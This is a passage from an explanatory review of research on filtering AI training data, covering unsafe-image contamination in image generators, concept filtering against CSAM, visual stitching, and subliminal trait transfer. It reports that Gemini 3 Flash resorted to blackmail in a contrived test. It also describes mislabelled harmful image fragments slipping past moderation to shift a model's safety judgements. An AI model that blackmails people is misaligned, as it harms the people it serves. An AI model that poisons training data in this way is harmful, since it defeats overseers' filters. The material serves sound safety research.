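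The researchers also trained every model from scratch, so they controlled all of its training data, whereas the developer of a VLM such as LLaVA starts with an encoder and language model that others trained. Starting with a filtered language model would help, but turning it into a VLM requires further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but they did not test captions, diagrams or scanned pages. If any of those covered the removed subject, the developer could restore that knowledge by accident.

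Finally, a VLM can learn the same fact from text or from an image, so filtering has to catch it in both. Suppose that a fact appears in ten documents and ten images, that the text filter has a recall of 95% and the image filter 80%, and that their errors are independent. The chance of removing all ten documents is about 60%, but the chance of removing all ten images as well is only about 6%. However, a model might not learn a fact from a single surviving copy.

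Users can also supply information missing from the model's training through images. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about a passage in the prompt. A VLM that reads scanned pages could presumably do the same with a photograph of that passage, and a safeguard that checks only typed text would miss the photograph.

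## What filtering achieved in models trained on images and text

The best controlled evidence on filtering image-text pairs comes from text-to-image models. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how safely VLMs behave when trained from scratch with and without filtering.

The nearest equivalent study filtered only the data for the last stage of training. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) removed the 247 samples that a text classifier flagged in LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data, then repeated the fine-tuning. They measured how often the model failed to refuse harmful text requests sent without an image. On one set of 200 requests, the smaller of two LLaVA models failed to refuse 26.5% of the time when trained on the original data and 22.5% when trained on the filtered data. Vicuna, the language model inside it, failed to refuse 9.5%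 of the time. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 10%, 6.5% and 5.5%.

Removing the samples helped, but both models remained less safe than the language models they were built on. The gains were small in absolute terms, at eight requests for the smaller model and seven for the larger. The test also measured whether a model refuses, which is weak evidence of what it knows.

### Varying the share of unsafe images

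Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a much more thorough experiment on a text-to-image model. They define a dataset's contamination rate as

*p* = *U* / *N*,

where *U* is the number of unsafe images and *N* the total number of images. A larger web dataset usually has more unsafe images simply because it has more of everything, so comparing existing models can't show whether the share or the number matters. The researchers therefore built training sets that held one constant while the other changed.

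The team started with 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. The team trained one model on the whole collection and another on the collection without the flagged images. For two more, it added copies of the flagged images, raising the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6%. It trained the remaining three on smaller sets. All seven models had the same design and 1.2 billion parameters, and all were trained for the same number of steps.

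Each model then produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless descriptions and 9,000 from descriptions meant to draw out unsafe content. LlavaGuard judged the results.

| Training set | Unsafe images | Unsafe share (*p*) | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million, filtered | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million, unfiltered | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million, copies added | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
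| 8.64 million, more copies added | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 million, all the unsafe images kept | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Raising the share of unsafe training data increased the share of unsafe images, but the effect levelled off. Going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one percentage point. The whole increase came from the 9,000 risky descriptions. Harmless descriptions produced about 1% unsafe images regardless of the training data, so most users would not notice the difference.

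The share of unsafe images mattered far more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images made 20.6% of outputs unsafe when spread among nearly 8 million images and 26.2% when spread among 1 million. With the share held at 1.2%, cutting the dataset from 8 million images to 1 million made no significant difference. The model trained on 100,000 images did worse, perhaps because such a small set lacks variety.

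Part of the reason is that these models were exposed to unsafe images equally often, even though the number of different unsafe images varied. Every model processed 256 images in each of 100,000 steps, or 25.6 million in all, repeating its dataset as needed. At a share of 1.2%, about 310,000 of those were unsafe, whether the model trained on 96,000 different unsafe images about three times each or 1,200 about 256 times each.

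To separate the effects of share and exposure, the team trained another model with a share of 0.6% for twice as long. This doubled its exposure but raised its unsafe outputs only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share at the original training length raised them by 1.6 percentage points. The difference is small and comes from one training run, but it is consistent with the other results.

Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. Friedrich and colleagues compared the models on FID, which measures how far generated images as a group differ from real ones, and on automatic scores for how well the images match their descriptions and how much they appeal to people. None of the three measures showed a consistent decline. This is unsurprising, since the filter removed only 1.2% of the data.

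### How much of the unsafe output comes from unsafe data?

Training on the unfiltered collection, 1.2% of which was unsafe, led to 20.6% unsafe outputs. The filtered model, trained with no flagged images, still produced 16.6%, so the flagged images account for only about four percentage points of the 20.6, or a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues call the unfiltered result a 17-fold amplification, which is correct as a ratio but misleading as a comparison.

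The ratio also depends on the test. On harmless descriptions, the same model produced 0.9% unsafe images, less than the share in its training data. On the full test, the ratio falls to about five at 5% contamination and below three at 9.6%, even though those models were less safe. The change in unsafe outputs is a more useful summary. Filtering this collection reduced them from 22.8% to 18.3% on the risky descriptions. The paper's larger estimate, that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from such descriptions, starts from the model with 5% contamination, a level the team created by adding copies of unsafe examples.

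The four-point effect itself looks solid. Five models trained on the filtered collection averaged 17.7%, and five trained on the unfiltered version averaged 21.8%. Results for the filtered models varied much more from run to run, but each averaged below every unfiltered model.

Harmless further training removed much of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four safety classifiers had judged safe. The filtered model's share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, while the unfiltered model's rose by 6 points to 26.6%, so the gap between them shrank from four points to 1.3. They suggest that the fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic images of every kind, including unsafe ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering held up better against harmless further training.

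### Could classifier errors explain the floor?

Friedrich and colleagues use the term "floor" for the unsafe output that remains at zero contamination. Errors by the LlavaGuard classifier could raise this floor. It may have missed unsafe images in the training data, so that the "zero" condition still contained some, or it may have wrongly flagged harmless images among the outputs.

To check whether LlavaGuard had missed unsafe images, the team ran three more classifiers over the training data and kept only images that all four classified as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data but lowered the floor by only three points, to 13.6%. One percent of the images that LlavaGuard had passed were flagged by at least two of the three new classifiers. The researchers consider this far too little to explain the floor. It could explain part of it, because a 1.2% share of unsafe images added four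 points in the main experiment, which is close to the three-point drop from the stricter filter.

The researchers also trained a model on 1.49 million real images from MONET, again removing whatever LlavaGuard flagged. Its floor was higher, at 23.1%, so the problem isn't limited to synthetic images. At a cut-off of 0.5, MONET's own safety scores flagged none of the 1.5 million images the researchers had drawn from it, whereas at least one of their four classifiers flagged 6.1%.

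False alarms among the outputs are harder to rule out. The same filtered model's measured unsafe rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers. The two lowest figures may not be the most accurate. One came from the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, a detector released with an earlier image generator. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports that this detector matched human judgements on only 59% of 400 generated images, while the best classifier in the comparison matched them on 89%.

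A rough calculation shows how much false alarms could matter. If a classifier has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and it flags a share *q* of the images, then the true unsafe share is

(*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) reports that its classifier has accuracy and recall of about 91% on images labelled by people, which implies a false-positive rate of about 9%. If those rates held here, about 11% of the images from risky descriptions would be unsafe, although LlavaGuard flagged 18.3%. But LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of the images from harmless descriptions, and with a false-positive rate that low, about 19% of the images from risky descriptions would be unsafe. Those images probably include more borderline cases than ordinary images do, so the true rate may lie between 11% and 19%. False alarms could explain the whole 18.3% only if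 LlavaGuard were wrong about harmless images twice as often as in its own test.

There is some evidence that LlavaGuard flags badly drawn images as unsafe. A quarter of the way through training, it judged 33.5% of the filtered model's images unsafe, double the final rate. The model had seen no more unsafe images by then than it had later, so malformed figures may have caused many of the flags. They could also account for some of the flags on the finished model's images.

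Errors of this kind inflate the results for both filtered and unfiltered models, so they cast more doubt on how much unsafe output remained after filtering than on the difference filtering made. All four classifiers ranked the filtered model as safer than the unfiltered one.

The floor also depends on the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns the description into numbers. With the training images unchanged, replacing the original encoder with CLIP's lowered the floor to 14.7%, and using SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to avoid unsafe content, lowered it to 9.6%.

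### Combining concepts learned separately

Friedrich and colleagues favour compositional generalisation as the explanation for the remaining floor. This is a model's ability to combine concepts it has seen separately. For example, a model that has seen green squares and red triangles may be able to draw a green triangle. Removing every green triangle from its training data would then achieve little, because the model could still learn "green" and "triangle" from other pictures.

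In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators can draw combinations missing from their training data, using small models trained from scratch on simple drawings. One experiment used four shapes and eight colours. They trained models on some of the 32 combinations and asked for the others. Models that had seen three quarters of the combinations drew every missing one correctly. Training on more combinations helped, but training on more pictures of the same ones did not. In a related set of experiments, accuracy on missing combinations was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, and 100% when it had appeared in six or more.

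A large and varied dataset shows each concept in many settings, and that variety lets a model produce combinations it has never seen, including harmful ones. A filter that judges each sample separately cannot prevent this even if it makes no mistakes, because each remaining picture is harmless on its own.

Models' ability to combine concepts is limited, however. When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with number, models that had seen three quarters of the combinations drew the right shape in only 10% of cases for the rest, often because the objects ran together. Models also struggled to go far beyond the values they had seen. One trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27. An earlier study, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), likewise reports that image generators can combine some concepts but unpredictably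 fail with others that seem no harder.

The results in *No Safe Dose* for different kinds of unsafe image are at least consistent with this explanation. Nudity made up 28% of the flagged training images but accounted for 1.8 of the four points that filtering removed. Weapons made up 37.5% and accounted for 0.8 points. Output showing hate or self-harm did not consistently rise as contamination increased. A model may need examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but a humiliating scene can consist entirely of ordinary people and objects in a particular arrangement.

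This evidence is still indirect, because Friedrich and colleagues attributed unsafe outputs to composition mainly by ruling out other explanations and did not trace any of those outputs to harmless training images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless, filtered data in practical settings.

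### Filtering out a whole concept

If a model can combine two harmless concepts into something harmful, a developer can try removing one of them altogether. To prevent image generators from producing CSAM, child-safety organisations advise developers to remove all pictures of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual material. Companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations.

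In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well concept filtering works, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for legal and ethical reasons. They removed pictures of children from two public datasets, left in pictures of glasses, and checked whether models trained on the filtered data could still produce images of a child wearing glasses. Human raters judged the images.

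The team first had difficulty building an accurate filter. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting children, including keyword lists, age estimation from faces, and VLMs that answered questions about each picture. On a labelled sample of about 10,000 pairs, the best method had a recall of 94% but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. A VLM that looked only at the image had a recall of 88% and wrongly flagged 11%.

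The most sensitive filter removed about 27% of each dataset. Creţu and colleagues estimate that it still left nearly 10,000 pictures of children in the smaller dataset (2.3 million images) and more than 500,000 in the larger one (34 million images).

Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but not enough to deter a determined user. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods offer limited protection for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and none for open-weight models, which anyone can train further. Better detection would not protect open-weight models. To simulate perfect filtering, they used a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing model had been trained. The model could not draw the character on request until it was trained further.

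The researchers acknowledge that the stand-in may not behave exactly like the material it represents, and note that glasses are a simpler addition to a picture. They also expect filtering to do worse on the much larger datasets behind commercial models, because a detector with the same recall misses more pictures in a larger dataset. The character experiment suggests that complete removal can be effective against people who only have access to the finished model, but complete removal is difficult with a detector that misses one picture in 16.

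### Damage to harmless concepts

Pictures of children also show playgrounds, parents and many other things, so removing them affects what a model learns about those subjects. Creţu and colleagues asked models trained on filtered and unfiltered data for pictures of a playground, a mother and a woman.

Filtering out pictures of children made the model trained on the larger dataset worse at drawing playgrounds. That dataset contained only pictures with human faces, and the researchers suspect that removing the pictures of children also removed most of the pictures of playgrounds. The smaller dataset had many pictures without people, and models trained on it did not have this problem. On both datasets, filtering made mothers look older in the generated pictures. On the larger one, it also made pictures of women and mothers look more like paintings than photographs.

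Switching to detectors with fewer false positives did not reliably prevent the side effects. Two of them disappeared on the larger dataset, but playgrounds became harder to produce on the smaller one. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from removing the concept itself, however accurate the detector.

Standard quality measures mostly did not detect these changes. Creţu and colleagues compared the models on four collections of image descriptions, using a measure similar to FID, and found significant differences in only two cases. The measure averages over many subjects, so a model can get much worse at a few of them without changing the score noticeably. For the same reason, the unchanged quality scores in *No Safe Dose* don't rule out similar damage. Friedrich and colleagues removed far less data, which makes serious damage less likely, but they did not test related concepts one by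 one.

### What carries over to models that produce text

Findings about the filters themselves should carry over best to VLMs, because a classifier makes the same mistakes on an image whatever kind of model later trains on it. A VLM developer trying to remove every picture of an everyday subject would probably face a similar choice between missing some of those pictures and removing unrelated ones.

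The classifiers may be much worse at catching hazardous knowledge than their usual test results suggest. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected generated images that are dangerous because of what they help people do, such as instructional diagrams and forged records. Many of these contain nothing violent or explicit. LlavaGuard caught 1.6% of 500 such images, and the best of five dedicated classifiers caught 44%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 91% when it checked separately for several signs of harm. None of the three wrongly flagged any of 200 harmless images of the same types.

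In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues used LlavaGuard both to filter the training data and to judge the output, so the experiment would have missed most dangerous diagrams at both stages. Its results concern what images depict, and we can learn little from them about hazardous knowledge in VLMs.

The damage to related concepts is also likely to carry over, though as poorer recognition instead of poorer drawing. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) links how well models that handle images and text perform on a concept to how often it appears in their pre-training data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations matter as well. For each pair of words in the captions of a large web dataset, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

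log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ],

which is high when *a* and *b* appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then trained a version of LLaVA whose image encoder had learned from that dataset. On two sets of questions about pictures, its accuracy was 15 points lower for the 5% of questions with the least familiar combinations than for the 5% with the most familiar. If a filter removed most pictures of children, a VLM might therefore become less reliable at recognising a playground, and also at recognising a child in one.

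The same results suggest that compositional generalisation carries over only partly. CLIP was 14 percentage points less accurate at naming an object in the least familiar pairings than in the most familiar ones, a relative drop of about 30%, and much larger versions of CLIP narrowed the gap only slightly. So removing a combination from an encoder's training data should make the model worse at recognising it, but probably won't prevent recognition entirely. A VLM can also combine concepts in words, since its language model has learned about many of them from text.

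Some direct evidence indicates that the choice of encoder also affects text output. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) reports that LLaVA wrote fewer harmful captions for unsafe images when its image encoder had undergone safety training. Fine-tuning on safe data may weaken safeguards in VLMs as well as in image generators, though probably for different reasons. It seems to make an image generator better at drawing, while Zong and colleagues found that it made a language model less likely to refuse.

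The percentages in *No Safe Dose* are unlikely to apply to VLMs. An image generator has to learn to draw an unsafe scene, but a VLM can describe one using what its language model learned from text. The finding that the share of unsafe images matters more than their number may not hold for hazardous knowledge either. Friedrich and colleagues measured broad categories such as nudity and violence, which a model learns from thousands of pictures. A specific fact may appear in only a few labelled diagrams, and adding millions of harmless images would not remove it.

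## How models combine fragments and labels across training samples

Like image generators, models that produce text can combine what they learn from separate harmless samples. They can infer a specific fact from hints scattered across thousands of samples, none of which a sample-level filter would have reason to remove. They can even pick up a habit or preference from samples that seem unrelated to it.

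### Facts that no single sample states

Out-of-context reasoning means using facts learned in training to reach conclusions that no training sample or prompt states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) introduced the form that matters most for filtering, in which a model infers a fact from evidence spread over many samples. The paper raises the concern that a developer could delete every document stating a dangerous fact and still leave enough hints in other documents for a model to work it out.

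They tested this with harmless facts. In the best-known experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on about 25,000 statements about five places identified only by made-up numbers. Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these places and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. One of the places was Paris, but no statement named it. A single distance puts a place on a circle around the known city. A second distance narrows it to the points where two circles cross, and a third usually identifies the right point. The researchers added some error to the distances, so a model would need more than three statements to be sure.

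The training statements covered only distances and directions, but when asked which city a number stood for, the fine-tuned model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer a multiple-choice question about food commonly eaten in the city. With dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

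GPT-3.5 did this without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them, again without written reasoning, and the model essentially failed on the cities. The fine-tuned model had therefore probably combined the evidence during training. This inference is hard to monitor because a reviewer of the data would find only distances, and a reader of the model's answers would see only the conclusion.

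Another experiment shows how little each sample can contribute. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on tosses of biased coins, some of which landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. A single head is only 1.14 times as likely from the second kind of coin as from the first, so a filter could not sensibly remove a sample for containing the word "heads". They calculate that telling the two kinds apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models were often wrong about the exact bias, but those trained on an 80% coin consistently gave a higher probability to 80% than those trained on a 70% coin. From this difference, the researchers correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

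The ability was unreliable, however. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of simple mathematical functions could usually write down the function, but they struggled with more complicated ones and were only slightly better than the baseline at combining two functions. In most of the tasks, every sample about the same hidden fact also carried the same invented name, which helped the models. When the researchers trained models on a mixture of two functions without naming either, the models still did better than the baseline but poorly overall.

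Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could do this with the far more complex facts that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both, which suggests that the ability may grow with scale, though OpenAI did not disclose enough about the two models to show that size was the reason. Their judgment therefore applies less to current models, which are much more capable.

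Samples can also change what a model learns from other samples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier findings that language models learn more from a source when other training data agrees with it than when it contradicts it. The effect of a false caption might therefore depend partly on how far the rest of the dataset agrees with the caption's source, and a filter that checks only the caption could not detect this.

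### Visual stitching

In *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues looked for the same ability in models that read images. They introduced the term *visual stitching* for a VLM's ability to combine visual information from several training samples that share the same text. The shared text links the samples, as the invented number did for Paris.

Their main experiment used harmless pictures, 20 each of food, animals and landmarks. They gave each picture an invented code, cut the picture into parts, and fine-tuned open-weight VLMs on each part paired with that code. They then tested whether a model connected the code with the whole picture and whether, when given no picture, it connected the code with the name of the thing shown, such as "pizza" or "Eiffel Tower".

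They scored the models by mean rank. For each picture, they sorted all 20 codes in its set by the probability the model gave them and counted how many wrong codes came ahead of the right one. A count of 0 means that the right code came first, and 19 means that it came last. The mean rank is the average of these counts over the 20 pictures, so lower is better. A model that ordered the codes at random would score, on average,

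(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) / 20 = 9.5.

A mean rank well below 9.5 shows that the model has learned something, but not that it would give the right answer. A model that always ranked the right code second would have a mean rank of 1, yet its most probable code would always be wrong.

All the models did well when tested on whole pictures. Most had mean ranks near 0, especially when the parts were not too small, and the worst result was below 3. Landmarks were the easiest, probably because a small area of a famous building can be distinctive, and food was the hardest. But this test is fairly easy to pass, since a whole picture contains the parts the model trained on and the model may only need to match those parts.

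The test with names is better evidence that a model has combined the parts, because the word "pizza" doesn't look like any of them. The model must work out what the parts show together and then link the code to the general concept. Results here were weaker and varied more. Most of the VLMs did better than chance, but when the parts were very small, most scored close to 9.5 on food and animals. Some of the difficulty came from linking any picture to a concept, since several models also struggled after training on whole pictures. Surprisingly, training on large parts gave better results than training on whole pictures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing several partial views of the same object helped the models generalise.

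The exceptions with very small parts were Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, two families of open-weight VLMs from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers suspect that these models benefited from how they record the position of each piece of an image and from training on images at many resolutions. The study did not test either explanation separately.

Models of around 10 billion parameters generally did best, and the smallest ones, with one or two billion, failed the test with names. In the Qwen2-VL family, performance stopped improving at 7 billion. Zhou and colleagues think the largest models may have memorised the training samples too closely to generalise from them. In *Connecting the Dots*, however, the more capable model did better, so the two studies together don't settle how the ability changes with scale.

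### Did the models use the ambiguous parts?

A simpler explanation for these results is that a model could link the code to the dog from one recognisable part of the picture, such as the dog's face. If so, the model would not be combining fragments, and a filter that caught the recognisable parts would solve the problem.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they chose parts that the models could not identify before fine-tuning, such as a patch of fur that might belong to several animals. During fine-tuning, the models became better at naming what each part came from, even though the training text contained only codes. Most likely, the models connected the patch of fur with clearer parts that had the same code.

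Second, they removed the parts from which a model could already recognise the subject and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The models did worse but still scored well above chance. Some of the remaining parts may have contained faint clues, since the researchers removed only those for which the right name ranked near the top of the model's guesses. But a model that adds up many faint clues is combining information across samples, which is the ability being tested.

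### What the result means for filtering

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with fragments of harmful images, giving the fragments misleading labels. Most of the fragments passed moderation, and the models' judgements of the original images shifted towards those labels.

Better classifiers would not fully solve this problem, because a fragment may show nothing harmful. Its caption may not look suspicious either, because it may be false only of the complete image, which the filter never sees. Recognising the problem requires information about how samples relate to each other, so Zhou and colleagues call for moderation that goes beyond individual samples, as dataset audits try to do.

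The experiment changed whether models called certain content safe. The models had already been trained on that kind of content and gained no new information about how to harm anyone, so the experiment does not show that a VLM can learn dangerous know-how in this way. A wrong judgement of this kind would still matter in a model that moderates images or decides what a child may see.

The conditions also favoured the effect. The fine-tuning sets contained only samples from a few dozen images, and those samples would be a tiny share of a dataset of a billion pairs. The researchers tested open-weight VLMs available in 2025 but no proprietary ones. As in the harmless experiment, they mostly measured how models ranked the possible answers, and a better ranking does not always change what a model writes.

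The effects were also unstable. Scores sometimes rose and fell sharply during training, and visual stitching appeared only under some training conditions. The researchers describe their demonstration as a proof of concept. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication, so it is unclear how well the result holds for newer or larger models, or for models trained from scratch.

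### When removing examples does not remove a trait

Filtering can also fail when nobody has tampered with the data. After pre-training, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations in which another model, the teacher, wrote the answers. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that when the teacher has a bad habit, deleting the answers that show it often works surprisingly poorly. In an earlier post, the same team found that most of the safety-relevant traits it examined in Gemini came from pre-training combined with SFT, not from later reinforcement learning.

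The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It sometimes doubted that the year was 2026. It also resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

To find the source of these traits, the researchers took the version of Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only pre-training and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts. The prompts came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that showed none of the traits at comparable levels. The researchers kept the prompts the same and varied the source of the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model, the fine-tuned model still showed two of the traits, doubt about the date and blackmail. Both were largely absent with Olmo's original training answers or with answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, so these two traits came mainly from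 the answers. Distress depended little on the source of the answers but fell when the prompts changed.

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. For doubts about the date, they picked out 734 of the 10,000 prompts, those where an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked out 540 where an answer involved role-play. They compared two ways of treating each group:

| Treatment of the selected prompts, with Gemini answers for all the others | Result |
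|---|---|
| Replace Gemini's answers with Olmo's | The trait largely disappeared |
| Delete the prompts and their answers | Almost no change |

A filter deletes examples, which leaves the model with no guidance on how to behave in the situations they covered, so it relies on what it learned from the other examples. Replacing the answers in those examples instead shows the model a different way to behave. If this explanation is right, developers who want to remove a habit should add good examples as well as remove bad ones.

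Using Gemini's answers for less than 1% of an otherwise Olmo-based dataset raised the rate of blackmail. These were answers to 89 prompts from a safety-related collection where one of the models had refused a request, and nobody filtering for blackmail would have looked there. The team thinks Gemini blackmails partly because it tends to play along with fictional roles, and that many kinds of answer can pass on this tendency.

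The researchers considered seven explanations for why filtering fails, which fall into five groups:

- Some mild examples of the trait are too subtle for the filter to recognise, and the model generalises from them to stronger forms.
- The teacher's answers transmit the trait through patterns unrelated to its meaning, which is called subliminal learning.
- The model infers from its training data what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, and that assistant has the trait. It may have learned about this character in pre-training or inferred it from the fine-tuning answers.
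- The prompts are responsible, either because they don't cover the situation in which the trait appears or because they themselves push the model towards it.
- Pre-training has fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

Changing only the answers largely removed date confusion and blackmail, so neither the prompts nor pre-training alone can explain those two traits. The three traits also responded differently to the same changes, so they are unlikely to all come from one general sense of "being Gemini". Mild examples of the traits and a character inferred from the answers both remain plausible explanations, and the experiments could not distinguish between them.

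The post is an informal, preliminary report on one family of models. Its blackmail results are harder to interpret than the others because Olmo rarely identified the opportunity to blackmail and may have lacked the ability. Still, the findings fit the suggestion by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering removes knowledge more easily than behaviour. They also weaken an assumption behind filtering, that a model will not learn a behaviour if its training data contains no examples of it.

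### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption most clearly in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and basic punctuation, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable change.

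Harmful traits also passed from teacher models to student models. Cloud and colleagues made a teacher that expressed violent and antisocial views by training it on insecure computer code, a method already known to have this effect. They had it solve school mathematics problems, then deleted solutions with wrong answers and any that another model flagged as even slightly suspect, which removed 56% of the solutions. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

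The researchers think it unlikely that the filters missed subtle references to owls or violence. There are few ways to hint at an owl with digits, and neither people nor models who examined the data could reliably identify such hints. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect. Numbers that influenced a copy of the teacher generally did not influence unrelated models, which should have been able to pick up any hint.

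Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same parameters. The idea is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change *d* to its parameters. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how each output changes with each parameter. A training step that brings the student closer to the teacher's output moves the student's parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. To check whether this agrees with the direction in which the teacher moved, we take the inner product of the two, which is positive when they broadly agree:

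*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the same direction as the teacher, except in the rare case where the square is zero. This holds whatever the input is about. But the theorem covers only one small step and does not predict how strong the resulting trait will be.

### How general is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how easily subliminal learning occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to it and leaving its original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions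 as the training, but in only about 13% when the test used none, compared with about 9% for the original model.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed transfer when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, which shows that LoRA is not necessary. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with chat models of four to seven billion parameters, so the effect might still depend on LoRA in larger models. Cloud and colleagues obtained many of their results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and nobody outside the company knows which method it used.

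Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need to be the same model. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference, and counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did. The table shows some of their results for students trained on numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
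|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row had more such students than chance would explain, so some transfer can occur between different models. It was usually very weak, which may be why others missed it. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested three animals for transfer in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models and found none. Tang and colleagues tested thousands of students under many conditions, so they could detect effects that a small test would miss.

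In another experiment, they replaced the numbers in the training data with random ones but kept each number's overall frequency the same, which destroyed any pattern within a list. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% survived in OLMo. Earlier studies of chat models had also found that similar changes removed most of the effect. At least in some models, then, much of the signal lies in how often each number appears across the whole dataset. No single list contains that information, so a filter that checks samples one at a time could not find it.

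The most relevant study for VLMs is *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the number experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B and examined how the student represented images afterwards. Training had not changed the student's image encoder, but its language model processes pictures as well as words. To measure a shift towards cats, for example, the researchers identified the direction in the model's internal activity that leads from pictures of other animals to pictures of cats, then measured how far the representations of unrelated pictures had moved along it. Of 56 students, 53 had shifted towards their teacher's favourite subject. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the full distance.

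Students mostly picked up the teacher's subject, and often not its attitude toward that subject. Images shifted about equally whether the teacher loved or hated the subject. When asked in words which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named cats 42% of the time and students of a cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference. Students named crimson as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

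The study shows that text can change how a VLM represents pictures even when the text describes nothing visual, and even careful image filtering would not prevent this. The shifts are small and the subjects harmless, so the study doesn't show that a VLM would acquire dangerous traits in this way.

Subliminal learning is probably not the main reason that filtering failed in Gemini. The Google DeepMind team notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. The traits also transferred unevenly, with the teacher doubting the date more often than its student but blackmailing less often. Tang and colleagues later found some transfer between different models, so different starting parameters no longer rule out subliminal learning entirely, but that transfer was mostly much weaker than the effects in Gemini.

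### Unintended transfer and deliberate insertion

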